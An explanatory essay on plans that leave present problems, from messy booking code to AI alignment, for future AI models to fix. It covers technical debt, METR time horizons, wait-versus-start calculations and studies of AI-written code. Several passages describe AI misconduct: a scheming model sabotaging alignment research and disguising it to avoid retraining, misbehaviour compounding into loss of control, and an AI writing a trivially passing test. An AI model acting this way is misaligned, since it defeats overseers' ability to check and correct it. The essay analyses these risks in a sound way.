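# Leaving Today's Problems to Future AI: The Risks of Plans That Depend on More Capable Models

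## What it means to leave a problem to future AI

A deferral plan leaves a present problem unsolved because people expect a more capable future AI to solve it. Some programmers leave flawed code for the next AI model to clean up. AI companies do something similar when they train stronger systems before they know how to control them, and count on AI to help work out how. The stakes are far higher for AI companies, but the reasoning is much the same and can fail in many of the same ways.

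Suppose a small company's programmers have built a working booking feature with an AI model's help. They know that the same price calculation sits in three files, several functions run to hundreds of lines, and nobody has written tests for cancellations. Cleaning up would take them two weeks, customers are waiting, and a new model that can do the job overnight will probably come out within months, so they ship the code as it is. Graham defends this kind of bet in *Stop worrying about technical debt*. Whenever a new frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at a given time) comes out, he has it search his company's code for problems that older models overlooked.

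A company that trains frontier models might have no method it trusts for aligning systems much more capable than its own staff, that is, for getting them to pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend. It might train the stronger models anyway, partly because it expects them to help find such a method. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) set the goal of building an AI system aligned well enough to help "solve all other alignment problems". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) keeps to the idea, giving as one reason for automating AI research that it "could help us solve alignment".

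### The five parts of a deferral plan

Any plan to leave a problem to future AI has five parts: the problem being put off, the burden of living with it in the meantime, the ability the planners expect a later model to have, the way the finished work will be checked, and the fallback if that ability doesn't arrive. People rarely write down all five, and they tend to notice the gaps only when they try.

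The problem needs a description narrow enough that somebody could recognise a solution. The programmers can easily specify that customers should see the same prices as before, that the calculation should sit in one place, and that tests should cover cancellations. This is harder for an AI company because its problem includes faults in systems that do not exist yet, and OpenAI expected some of those faults to be entirely new.

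An unsolved problem causes trouble every day. The booking code produces bugs, and each feature the programmers build on top of it takes longer and leaves the next model more to untangle. For an AI company, the trouble includes any harm an imperfectly aligned model does before a solution arrives. That harm can grow quickly if the company keeps releasing more capable models while it waits, since the same fault matters more in a more capable model.

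Expecting the next model to be better is too vague a basis for a plan. The programmers need a model that can merge three price calculations in a codebase of this size without breaking anything, and they need it before the mess slows them down badly. A company that leaves alignment to AI needs systems that can find an alignment method in time to apply it to the models that require it. Those systems must also do the research honestly, which is itself an alignment problem.

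Someone then has to check whether the model has done the job. Tests answer part of that question for the booking code, if they are real tests. Graham recalls an AI model writing him one that only asserted that one equals one, which no code could fail. Alignment has no comparable set of tests. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, acknowledges in its essay *When AI builds itself* that people may be unable to build and verify the tools they would need to tell whether misalignment is shrinking or growing.

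The fallback is what people do if the ability comes late, never comes, or comes in a model they cannot use. The programmers can set aside two weeks and clean the code by hand, as long as somebody there still understands it. An AI company could stop training stronger models, but the effect would depend on its competitors. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It thinks a pause by one company alone would change which company leads and accomplish much less.

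### Technical debt

Programmers had a term for postponed work long before AI could write code. Technical debt is the extra future work that a team creates by taking a shortcut in its software now. The metaphor goes back to Ward Cunningham's short conference report, *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (1992), about WyCASH+, a program for managing portfolios of short-term securities. His small team had developed the program from a working prototype and rewritten its mature parts many times. Cunningham wrote that shipping first-time code "is like going into debt". A little debt speeds development if the team repays it promptly with a rewrite. Otherwise, "every minute spent on not-quite-right code counts as interest", and the debt can bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill.

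Cunningham meant this partly as a defence of borrowing. Programmers then usually worked out a program in detail before writing any of it, which he likened to paying the full price up front. He thought a team that borrowed a little and repaid it quickly would get to a better product sooner.

In his report, he writes of debt and interest. Other writers have added the principal, which is the work needed to fix the code. The software blog A Smart Bear compares the period after a hurried first release to the early years of a mortgage, when the borrower pays mostly interest. The team fixes the worst bugs but not the design faults that cause them. For the booking feature, the principal is the two-week cleanup. The interest is the extra time the programmers spend updating three files whenever a price rule changes, plus the refunds when they forget one.

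A financial loan is an imperfect model of leaving a problem to future AI. Fowler warns in *Technical Debt* that shortcuts help only until the poor design starts to waste more time than it saved, which he says happens within weeks, not months. Graham puts the gap between model releases at "often a matter of a few months". If Fowler is right, and the same holds for teams that work with AI, a team that keeps building on poor code could already be working more slowly by the next release than if it had taken care at the start.

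Leaving a problem to future AI also differs from the debt Cunningham described. His programmers soon rewrote the code themselves, with tools they already had. A team that defers to future AI expects AI labour to become so cheap that the work will cost almost nothing. Cunningham also valued the rewriting because it was "key to understanding", and every member of his team kept at least a general knowledge of all the source code. When a model does the rewriting, the code may improve while the programmers learn very little about it.

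### Agents, scheming and self-improvement

This labour comes from agents, which are AI models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and running code. A chatbot can suggest how to merge the three price calculations, but an agent can also open the files, make the change, run the tests, read the error messages and try again, so a programmer can imagine leaving the whole cleanup to one.

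Duplicated code stays visible to whoever comes to fix it, but a model doing alignment research might hide the fault it was asked to help find. A model may do this research badly because it lacks the skill, which is an ordinary failure. It may also be scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a goal its developers did not intend. A scheming model could do the research badly on purpose and make the result look good, especially if an honest result would lead people to retrain it. A check that is good enough for ordinary mistakes might miss this deliberate failure.

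The longest version of the plan involves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors. Anthropic says this has not happened yet and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. The systems meant to solve alignment would then also be producing the next models that need it. Anthropic describes two ways this could go. Models might prove aligned enough, and good enough at research, to find solutions "that we have not yet reached", or the rare misbehaviour of present models might compound from one generation to the next until people lose control. Anthropic says that which way it would go is among the things it is least certain about.

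### How deferral differs from delegation and prioritising

People often hand work to AI or put it off without making a deferral plan. Delegation uses a tool that already exists. If the programmers ask one of today's agents to merge the price calculations this afternoon, they can check the result the same day, and if it is bad they have lost an afternoon. If they leave the work to a future model, they have no result to check yet.

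People who prioritise in the ordinary sense put a problem off because something else matters more, without assuming anything about future abilities. Cunningham's team did this when it shipped first and rewrote later. One way to tell prioritising from leaving a problem to future AI is to ask whether people would still wait if they knew that no model would ever be better than today's. The programmers are prioritising if they would still ship the messy booking code, because the customers are worth it and they plan to clean it up by hand in March. If they would fix the code now instead, they have been counting on a future model.

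The outcome alone doesn't show whether anyone planned to leave a problem to future AI. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic describes it as "long-deferred cleanup" that would not otherwise have happened. This shows that a later model can clear an old backlog, but it was a deferral plan only if somebody had left those errors alone because they expected a model to fix them one day.

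Real plans often mix the categories. OpenAI says that it already has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Giving that system an alignment experiment to run is delegation. The company is also working towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It is deferring any alignment problem that it leaves open now because it expects that future system to solve it.

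### Why waiting looks attractive now

The appeal of waiting comes largely from a measured trend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks how long a task can be before frontier models fail at it. METR pays skilled professionals to complete software tasks and times them. It runs AI agents on the same tasks, fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the human working time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this length the 50 percent time horizon. The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can work unattended, and agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

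Anthropic reports that in March 2024 its best model could handle software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and that two years later the figure was twelve hours. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), introduced a new set of tasks, some far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

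A horizon that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) over *t* months, so one that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year. In January, METR (2026) had put the doubling time at about 196 days over the long run, which gives less than fourfold growth a year, and at about 131 days for models since 2023. Even people who follow the trend professionally have found it hard to keep up. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed in January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months, Cotra (2026) called that guess much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Someone who has watched this progress can reasonably ask why they should spend two weeks on a cleanup now.

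The growth rate of time horizons is better established than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to include uncertainty in the human working times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But if the working times were systematically off by as much as individual people differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 50 percent chance of success is also a low bar for unattended work on code that customers depend on.

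How far the trend carries over to everyday work is disputed. METR's original tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a computer can score, whereas most jobs involve other people and a good deal of background knowledge. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI on their own internal work. At an 80 percent success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam made his projections by converting scores on a different capability index into METR's units, which adds some error, so the exact multiples are uncertain. The direction of the gap seems reliable, since OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones.

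This matters more for the AI company than for the programmers. Merging duplicated code under a good set of tests is close to what METR measures. Alignment research also requires choosing directions and judging arguments, and some of METR's new tasks test these skills. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models have improved at evaluation design, where METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. But Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, so a company that defers alignment has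 no doubling time for them on which to base its plans.

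## When waiting pays and when it does not

If planners have a doubling time, they can calculate whether waiting would get a job finished sooner. Astronomers did this for computers in 1999. The simplest version of the calculation favors waiting, but it leaves out most of what can go wrong in the meantime.

### The wait calculation

Suppose a task would take *W* months at today's speed, and tools double in speed every *D* months. Whoever does the work has to keep the tools they started with. If they start after *s* months, those tools are 2^(*s*/*D*) times as fast as today's, and they finish at month

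*s* + *W*/2^(*s*/*D*).

Each month of waiting delays the start but also shortens the work. Waiting can bring the finish date forward only if *W* is greater than *D*/ln 2, which is about 1.44*D*. Any shorter task finishes soonest if work begins today. For a longer task, the best time to start is (*D*/ln 2) × ln(*W* ln 2/*D*) months from now. The work then takes *D*/ln 2 months, however large the task was.

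If a task would take 36 months with today's tools, and tools double in speed every 12 months, some delay gets it done sooner because the task is longer than the 17.3-month threshold. The best time to start is after 12.7 months, when the tools are about twice as fast. The work then ends at month 30, six months earlier than if it had begun at once.

If progress instead stops at month 6, and the workers don't notice and wait until month 12.7 as planned, their tools will be only 1.41 times as fast as today's. They will finish at month 38.1, two months later than if they had started at once. If they had noticed the stall and started at month 6, they would have finished at month 31.5, still earlier than if they had started at once. The harm comes from continuing to wait after progress has stopped, which is an easy mistake to make with AI models because months can pass between releases and a stall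 at first looks much like an ordinary gap.

The calculation goes back to *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999), a half-serious paper by five astronomers at the University of Arizona. They took Moore's law to mean that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. At that rate, waiting saves time only if a computation would take more than 26 months on current machines. A computation that needed 41.2 months would finish 3.25 months sooner if the researchers first took a year off and then bought a new computer. *Simulations* (2012) repeats the argument for scientific computing and warns that Moore's law is "not a law but an extrapolation" and will fail at some point.

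Kennedy's *Interstellar Travel* (2006) applies the same reasoning to starships, where a later, faster crew may overtake an early one. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes his figures for a journey of six light years, about the distance to Barnard's Star. If growth continues at 1.4 percent a year, the best time to leave is in about 635 years, and the trip then takes 145 years. Kennedy wanted to show that waiting has a limit, because every delay after the best date means a later arrival. If the growth rate changes, leaving earlier may be better. In a passage reproduced on the blog Centauri Dreams, he adds that travellers would be wrong to wait in the hope of a breakthrough beyond the known rate of growth. People who leave a problem to future AI can make the same mistake when they count on a leap that no measured trend supports.

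AI companies face a version of this choice when they train models. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) asked when a developer with a fixed deadline should start. They found that the best run lasts 1/*g* years, which equals *D*/ln 2, where *g* is the yearly growth rate of whatever improves during the wait. Their figures for progress in chips and algorithms gave 1.2 years. A later estimate by Epoch AI, the research organisation where they did this work, puts the limit at about nine months, with a range from six to fourteen.

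Developers don't seem to make this calculation in practice. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* compares the model's predictions with 95 past training runs. None lasted longer than six months, which fits all but the shortest predicted limits. But the average run used chips two and a half years out of date, and new chips came out only every year or two, so a short delay would usually not have brought better ones. AI models are also released at intervals, so a wait that ends just before a release gains very little.

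The assumption that workers must keep their first tools often fails for AI, because a team can switch to a better model during a project. In the 36-month example, a team that starts at once and upgrades continuously finishes at month 19.5, or at month 26.4 if progress stops at month 6. Both dates are earlier than any that waiting could achieve.

Upgrading helps less when a team cares about cost, because the team still pays the early price for the early work. Sevilla and colleagues make this point about hardware. They argue that on a fixed budget, being able to swap chips midway makes no difference, because the developer gets the most computing by spending all the money at the best moment.

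The programmers with the booking code are also tempted to wait because of cost. Their cleanup would take two weeks, which is far too short for waiting to make it finish sooner. Even if tools doubled in speed every two months, any job that would take less than about 2.9 months with today's tools would finish soonest if started now.

### When the problem grows during the wait

*Identification and Measurement of Technical Debt Requirements in Software Development* (2021), a review of the research, describes a rule software engineers have for deciding when to fix technical debt. A team should fix it now if the work required (the principal) is less than the total extra work the debt would otherwise cause over the life of the software (the interest). Since that lifespan is usually unknown, teams add up the interest to a chosen date.

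The rule takes today's principal as its yardstick. In a deferral plan the principal changes, because the mess grows while the labour to fix it gets cheaper. Let the repair cost *C* today. The problem grows at a yearly rate *r*, the cost of repairing a given amount of it falls at a yearly rate *g*, and living with it costs *k* a year. Repairing it after *t* years then costs, in total,

*C*·e^((*r*−*g*)*t*) + *k*·*t*.

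Suppose, purely for illustration, that *C* is 100 and *k* is 10. Suppose also that *r* is 0.5, so the problem grows by about 65 percent a year, and *g* is 1, so a given repair gets about 63 percent cheaper each year. Deferring for one year then costs 70.7 if progress continues, compared with 100 for a repair today. If progress stalls at the outset, *g* is zero and deferring for a year costs 174.9. Deferral therefore either saves 29.3 or loses 74.9, and it lowers the expected cost only if the chance of a stall is below about 28 percent.

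| Length of wait | Total cost if progress continues | Total cost if progress stalls at once | Break-even chance of a stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 82.9 | 133.4 | 34% |
| 1 year | 70.7 | 174.9 | 28% |
| 2 years | 56.8 | 291.8 | 18% |
| 3 years | 52.3 | 478.2 | 11% |

With these figures, a longer wait saves more if all goes well, but only up to about 3.2 years. After that, the saving starts to shrink because another year of living with the problem costs more than the year's drop in the repair bill. A longer wait also leaves less margin if progress stalls.

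Planners can accept a higher chance of a stall if they are prepared to stop waiting early. Suppose they plan to wait a year, but would recognise a stall after six months and do the repair then. In that case, a stall brings a total burden of 133.4 instead of 174.9, and deferral is worthwhile as long as the chance of a stall is below about 47 percent.

The answer is very sensitive to *g*. *You should delay engineering heavy research*, an early 2025 post by an AI safety researcher, suggests assuming that total coding time halves every year, which makes *g* about 0.69. With everything else unchanged, deferring for a year then costs 92.4 if progress continues, and a stall risk of about 9 percent is enough to cancel the benefit.

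The effort needed to repair code may also fall more slowly than the effort needed to write it. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026), an experience report on developing software with AI, describes a project whose scoring logic spread through the code in many copies. Each copy took almost no effort to generate, but every later change had to touch all of them. The problem stayed hidden while the software supported only one way of grading. When the developer proposed a cleaner design, the AI assistant advised against it as over-engineering. The report concludes that technical debt became easy to incur but not easy to service. A team that estimates *g* from how quickly models produce new features will probably overestimate it.

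Assuming a constant *r* is also optimistic, at least for a long wait. The programming blog One Happy Fellow describes technical debt whose burden grows faster than the debt itself, because the developers no longer understand the code correctly and each change starts to produce more bugs than it fixes. *Strategic Technical Debt* (Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari, 2026) calls a shortcut contagious when other parts of the software rely on it, so that repairing it takes more work as the software grows. The three copies of the price calculation could become contagious as soon as other features start to call them.

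### Losses that nobody can undo

Waiting can do worse than raise the cost of a repair, because some problems can cause permanent damage before anyone fixes them. If the yearly chance of an irreversible loss *L* is *h*, waiting *t* years adds *L* × (1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*) to the expected cost, or roughly *h*·*L*·*t* when *h* is small.

In the one-year example, waiting saves 29.3 if progress continues. If the possible loss is 1,000, ten times the cost of the repair, a 3 percent chance of that loss cancels the saving. If the possible loss is a million, a chance of 1 in 34,000 is enough. The price of AI labour then hardly matters, because even a free repair would save at most 100, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of the loss would cancel that.

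Most bad code carries no such risk. If the booking system overcharges people, the company can refund them, restore the old version and rewrite the calculation. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari use the word "toxic" for the exceptions, such as a security hole, a live database without a backup or careless handling of regulated data. They suggest identifying these by asking whether the shortcut would already have done any harm if the project ended tomorrow. Duplicated code does no further harm once a product is abandoned, but a leak of customers' card numbers does damage whether or not the product succeeds. The programmers can therefore leave the triplicate calculation for a while, but they should protect customers' card numbers today.

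Alignment belongs in the same category as the card numbers, but the possible loss is much larger. If people lost control of a highly capable AI system, they might never regain it, and they might never be able to use a better model to fix the problem. Nobody knows how likely this is in any given year, but when the possible loss is that large, even a very low probability can outweigh everything a company saves by waiting.

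Better models make the booking code easier to repair without making it more dangerous. But for an AI company, the progress that makes alignment research easier also tends to raise *h* and *L*, since faults matter more in more capable models. The company has some control over this, since it decides how fast to train stronger models, which ones to release and how closely to watch them. A plan to leave alignment to future AI is much safer if the company holds back its most capable systems in the meantime.

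Holding back more capable models also does irreversible harm. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares the world to a heart patient who could wait for a safer operation but might die first. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might prevent many of these deaths. He models only the interests of people alive now. In most of the cases he considers, the best delay is at most a few years, unless the initial danger is very high and safety improves slowly. Someone who also counts future generations would accept a longer delay for the same gain in safety, because they would consider extinction a far greater loss. Both arguments are about delaying superintelligence, so a company that goes ahead with it and delays the safety work instead gets none of the benefit.

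### What waiting can buy

There is a serious case for leaving some work until later, partly because labour may become cheaper and partly because people learn which problems matter. The philosopher Toby Ord made the second argument about existential risks, which are threats of human extinction or of a permanent collapse in humanity's prospects. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), he imagines somebody who spends ten years on making self-improving AI safer. She may then find that another part of the problem was more important, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work without her. Ord calls the difficulty of seeing distant problems clearly nearsightedness. He thought it meant that specific research done in 2014 could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

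Bostrom argues that researchers will learn especially fast once a system exists, because they can then test it directly and perhaps use it to help with the work. Before that, they can only study its predecessors and guess which methods will carry over. He expects a "safety windfall" in the first weeks or months, and fairly fast progress for about a year after that. He assumes this pattern in his model rather than measuring it, but it is plausible. It supports leaving some alignment work until the system exists, provided that the developer then pauses long enough to do that work before release.

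The argument that waiting reduces the labour needed is strongest for work that is mostly engineering. In *You should delay engineering heavy research*, a researcher reviewed the papers he had worked on in 2024 and judged half of them mistimed. One came out of a competition in which some teams tried to extract secrets from language models and others tried to protect those secrets. Most of the effort went into building the platform, and the models in the contest were soon outdated. He thought the same paper would take much less work in 2026 and have more relevant results. His rule for any big new project is to write down why it needs doing this year and not in two years, when it might take a quarter of the engineering time.

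Some problems also disappear. If customers ignore the booking feature and the company drops it, the programmers never have to clean it up. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari treat a shortcut in an untested product as an option, because the team has to do the cleanup only if the product succeeds. In their illustrative calculation, a team that gives its product a 30 percent chance should value a promise to repair the code at about 23 percent of its face value. But the shortcut loses much of its advantage if a failed product leads to a new one that can reuse well-built parts. In the same calculation, the confidence a team needs before it commits to the product also rises from 57 to 88 percent as the cleanup debt grows. The paper is theoretical and has no data on real companies, but its basic point is hard to dispute. Some alignment problems may likewise disappear if they are specific to model designs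 that developers later abandon.

### Work that loses value if it waits

Ord thought early effort was especially valuable when it changes the direction of later work, improves people's abilities or brings in more people. He suggested that an hour spent on recruiting could produce a hundred hours of later work. He also said, with less confidence, that some research consists of long chains of steps that must be done in order, so extra workers at the end cannot make up for a late start.

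Ord's nearsightedness argument for postponing specific research depends on how far away the problem is, and he thought it was far away. He cited a survey of experts whose median estimate gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among the most prominent researchers. That left 25 to 35 years, whereas OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. His argument is much weaker with so little time, and a series of dependent steps that once fitted comfortably may no longer fit.

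Cotton-Barratt (2015) replied to Ord in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that a danger might arrive early, when only people already at work could do anything about it, whereas many more people would have a chance to work on a late one. He compared the safety problem if AI arrived within 20 years of 2015 with the problem if it arrived 20 to 70 years after 2015, and assumed that extra work on a problem is worth less the more work it gets in total. By the median estimates of colleagues he asked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, early AI was 0.22 times as likely as late AI, present work would be 1.5 times as well aimed at the early problem, and the late problem would eventually receive ten times as much work. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so extra work on the early scenario was worth about three times as much as extra work on the late one.

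A second model, in which work attracts further work, reversed the result and made work on the late scenario about one and a half times as valuable. Each number rests on only five to eight guesses, so neither ratio is very reliable. Cotton-Barratt's underlying point, that a company planning only for help to arrive before the danger has done nothing to prepare for the danger coming first, doesn't depend on either ratio.

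Present work may also determine how useful later AI is. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* discusses the view that most AI safety work will happen at "crunch time", just before the most dangerous systems arrive, and that what people do now is marginal. That follows if human and AI work add up, because ten units of human work hardly matter next to a thousand units from AI. If they multiply, doubling the human groundwork doubles the final result. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people can direct AI research well only in fields they already understand fairly well, which is a reason to expect some multiplication. The argument is most convincing for conceptual work such as decision theory, where much of the difficulty is asking the right question, and less convincing for building another test platform.

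*You should delay engineering heavy research* is a post in favour of delay, but even it has a long list of exceptions. It recommends going ahead at once with finding security flaws, removing obstacles that hold up other researchers, building skills that will last, and showing policymakers what present systems do. A commenter liked the idea of saving effort for a final sprint on safety but worried that people might "overshoot the optimal point without realizing it". Someone who overshoots in the wait calculation loses a few months, but overshooting in a sprint to align a dangerous system could mean that the work comes too late to be of any use.

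Money saved for later can disappear as well. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models when donors should spend on the safety of artificial general intelligence and concludes that they should probably be spending more now. It names the FTX Foundation as one of the funders with a crucial role, but the foundation collapsed in November 2022 along with its parent company, a cryptocurrency exchange.

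### When deferral is sound

Leaving a problem to future AI makes sense when the effort needed to fix it is falling faster than the problem is growing, and by enough to outweigh the harm the problem does in the meantime. Planners need evidence of this for the kind of work they are putting off. A trend in writing new code is weak evidence about how hard it will be to untangle old code, and even weaker evidence about how hard it will be to judge an alignment method.

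The wait also needs to be shorter when AI progress is more likely to stall. Nobody can estimate that risk precisely, so it is sensible to set a deadline in advance. If no available model can do the job by then, people start on it with the tools they have. The deadline is of little use unless somebody is still able to do the work.

Waiting is worthwhile only if any irreversible loss in the meantime is unlikely and small enough that the expected loss is less than the saving. Postponing the cleanup of untidy code often meets this condition easily. Postponing alignment work could meet it only if developers kept the danger low while they waited, which would mean limiting what they train and release until the promised solution had arrived and passed its tests. A company that keeps scaling up while it waits cannot justify the delay by arguing that research will be cheaper later.

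The planners should also start now on any work that makes the rest easier to do or check. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari warn start-ups against skimping on measurement, because a team that does so can't tell whether its experiment worked. The programmers can leave the duplicated calculation to a future model and still write the missing cancellation tests this week. Similarly, an AI company should develop ways to detect misalignment before it trains systems that might hide it.

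## How postponed work builds up in AI-written software

Programmers disagree about whether problems in AI-written code are building up faster than they are becoming easier to fix. Some argue that teams should now take more shortcuts than before, while others expect shortcuts to create problems faster than any model can fix them. Since 2025, researchers have gathered evidence on this question from public software projects and from tests in which agents extend their own code.

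### The case for borrowing more

For most of his career, Graham tried to prevent technical debt from the start. He changed his mind in 2026, when models became much better at both writing code and cleaning it up. In his experience, debt did so much harm because the cleanup never happened. The work was tedious and risky, and a developer who deleted 2,000 lines of bad code got less credit than one who shipped a feature. An agent can do the cleanup in the background, so it no longer competes with features for people's time. Graham expects the next models to find whatever today's models miss. He also thinks AI will probably be able to rebuild much of today's code from scratch, with a cleaner design, by about mid-2027.

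He would rather founders worried about "learning debt", the time spent perfecting a product before finding out whether anybody wants it. He built quick first versions of two products, Shop It To Me and Hawku, and developer teams later rebuilt major parts of both around the features that had proved useful. The examples support shipping early, but they don't show that a model could have done the rebuilding, since people did it.

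In *You're Not Taking On Enough Tech Debt*, SingulariTea makes a similar argument. When interest rates are low across the economy, it makes sense to borrow more, and SingulariTea argues that steady improvement in technology has the same effect in software. Programmers in the 1990s could neglect speed because the next generation of processors would run their programs faster. In SingulariTea's view, language models have made technical debt so much easier to manage that programmers should now write slightly worse code and leave the mess to a future model. SingulariTea acknowledges that this depends on coding models continuing to improve, and expects people to take fewer shortcuts in critical software such as a rocket's.

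The comparison with processors is weaker than it looks, because faster processors sped up old programs without anyone changing them. A better model reduces the debt in old code only if somebody uses it to make the repairs and checks the result.

Graham also limits his advice. He wants AI reviews of new code, and enough structure for an agent to understand what it is changing. If the code is a complete mess, "eventually neither you nor the agent can reason about it", so his advice works only for teams that keep their code well short of that point. He would still plan the architecture (the overall division of the software into parts) in advance, because changing it later is much more trouble.

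### The subprime objection

One Happy Fellow, in *The Subprime Technical Debt Crisis*, doubts that teams will show this restraint. The essay grants that putting off repairs is rational if models improve every couple of months. But teams then add features until the codebase is as complicated as the current tools can handle. When a better model arrives, they fix part of the debt but also write new features faster than before, and the code soon reaches the new limit. This works while models keep improving. Once the gains level off, the teams own millions of lines that no person or tool can understand, and no better model is coming to fix them. In the break-even calculation, the problem grows as fast as repairs get easier, so waiting saves nothing.

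This is a prediction about behaviour, and the essay has no data to support it. A disciplined team could begin with a cleanup whenever a new model comes out, as Graham does, but some evidence suggests that most organisations lack this discipline. For *The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI*, Anderson, Parker and Tan (2025) interviewed software developers in industries from insurance to defence. Developers admitted that they "sneak in" repairs during maintenance because their leaders rarely approve time for repairs. They also report that most organisations spend less than 20 percent of their technology budget on reducing technical debt. Cheap AI labour makes repairs easier to approve, but a manager who wants more features can use it for those instead.

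Steve Krouse objects to relying on AI for the repair. His *Vibe code is legacy code* (2025) discusses vibe coding, in which people have an AI write software and mostly ignore the code. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Krouse says that people who don't understand their code can only ask AI to fix it, "which is like paying off credit card debt with another credit card". The comparison is apt if the fix consists of more code that nobody has read, but less so if the new card has a much lower interest rate, as Graham and SingulariTea believe. Krouse doesn't object to vibe coding for prototypes and throwaway projects, because nobody has to maintain them.

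### How the debt accumulates

Postponed work starts to build up because an agent can write code much faster than people can read it. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) give the example of a compiler that Anthropic had Claude write. Within a few weeks, Claude had added nearly 500,000 lines in 3,957 commits (saved sets of changes). Liu and colleagues think it unlikely that people thoroughly review all the code at that pace.

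Programmers then review the code only by checking whether it runs. A developer quoted in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) said, "You first let it run, and if it works, you keep moving forward." Suppose the programmers with the booking feature ask an agent to add a group discount. They try a booking for ten people, see the right price and release the change.

Agents often add code where a careful programmer would reorganise what is already there. An agent might update only two of three price calculations, or add a fourth, without the developers noticing. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) followed the model Claude Opus 4.7 as it extended a command-line tool over eight rounds. The main function grew from 38 lines to 240. It repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options, and the model never moved the shared logic into one place. An engineer at an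 AI company told Anderson and colleagues that one reason for this kind of inconsistency is that the AI can't see how a team has done things before.

By now the programmers may not know which calculation is right. When a customer complains, they hand the bug to an agent and rely on tests to check the fix, as some of the teams in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* did. Meanwhile, somebody builds a loyalty scheme that reads its prices from the faulty copy. The shortcut now affects the loyalty scheme too, because correcting that copy would also change customers' points.

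### Technical debt and comprehension debt

The duplicated calculation in this example is technical debt. The programmers also have comprehension debt, which is the gap between the code a team is responsible for and the code anyone on the team understands. A team can have either kind of debt without the other. If nobody has read a tidy, well-tested program, the team has little technical debt but a lot of comprehension debt. An untidy program has technical debt, but someone who has maintained it for ten years may still understand it well.

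The distinction matters for a plan that defers work because a future model can clear technical debt without reducing comprehension debt. If the model rewrites the booking code and nobody learns the new version, the programmers can no longer fall back on doing the work by hand.

*Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) points out that people can delegate a lot to AI and still keep comprehension debt low if they check, explain and maintain what they get. But a single component that nobody understands can create a large debt if the rest of the software depends on it. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) defines the debt for one person and one task, because different tasks require different levels of understanding. For example, a programmer might understand the booking page well enough to change its wording but not its refund rules.

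Comprehension debt is hard for developers to notice in their own projects. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) draws on 621 diaries by 207 students. Some students had accepted AI code that worked, and discovered how little they understood only when they had to change it. One struggled with even the simplest syntax of the language. Professionals may fare better, since students are still learning to program, but practitioners gave similar accounts in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026). They said the debt can go unnoticed while the code works and the tests pass, and one described getting lost in their own projects. They also used AI to explain unfamiliar code, which reduces some of the debt, although a plausible explanation doesn't always lead to lasting understanding. The paper recommends that reviewers check what the code does and also ask colleagues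 to explain their reasoning.

### What happened in real projects

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. It matched them with 1,380 similar projects that had not adopted Cursor and compared how the two groups changed over the same months. This design accounts for fixed differences between projects and trends that affect all of them, but not for every difference between teams that choose Cursor and teams that don't.

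Adopters added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but that gain had disappeared after two months, while the technical debt lasted longer. Warnings from static analysis, which checks code for likely faults without running it, rose by 30 percent on average, and the code's total complexity rose by 42 percent. Duplication rose by 7 percent, too little to rule out chance.

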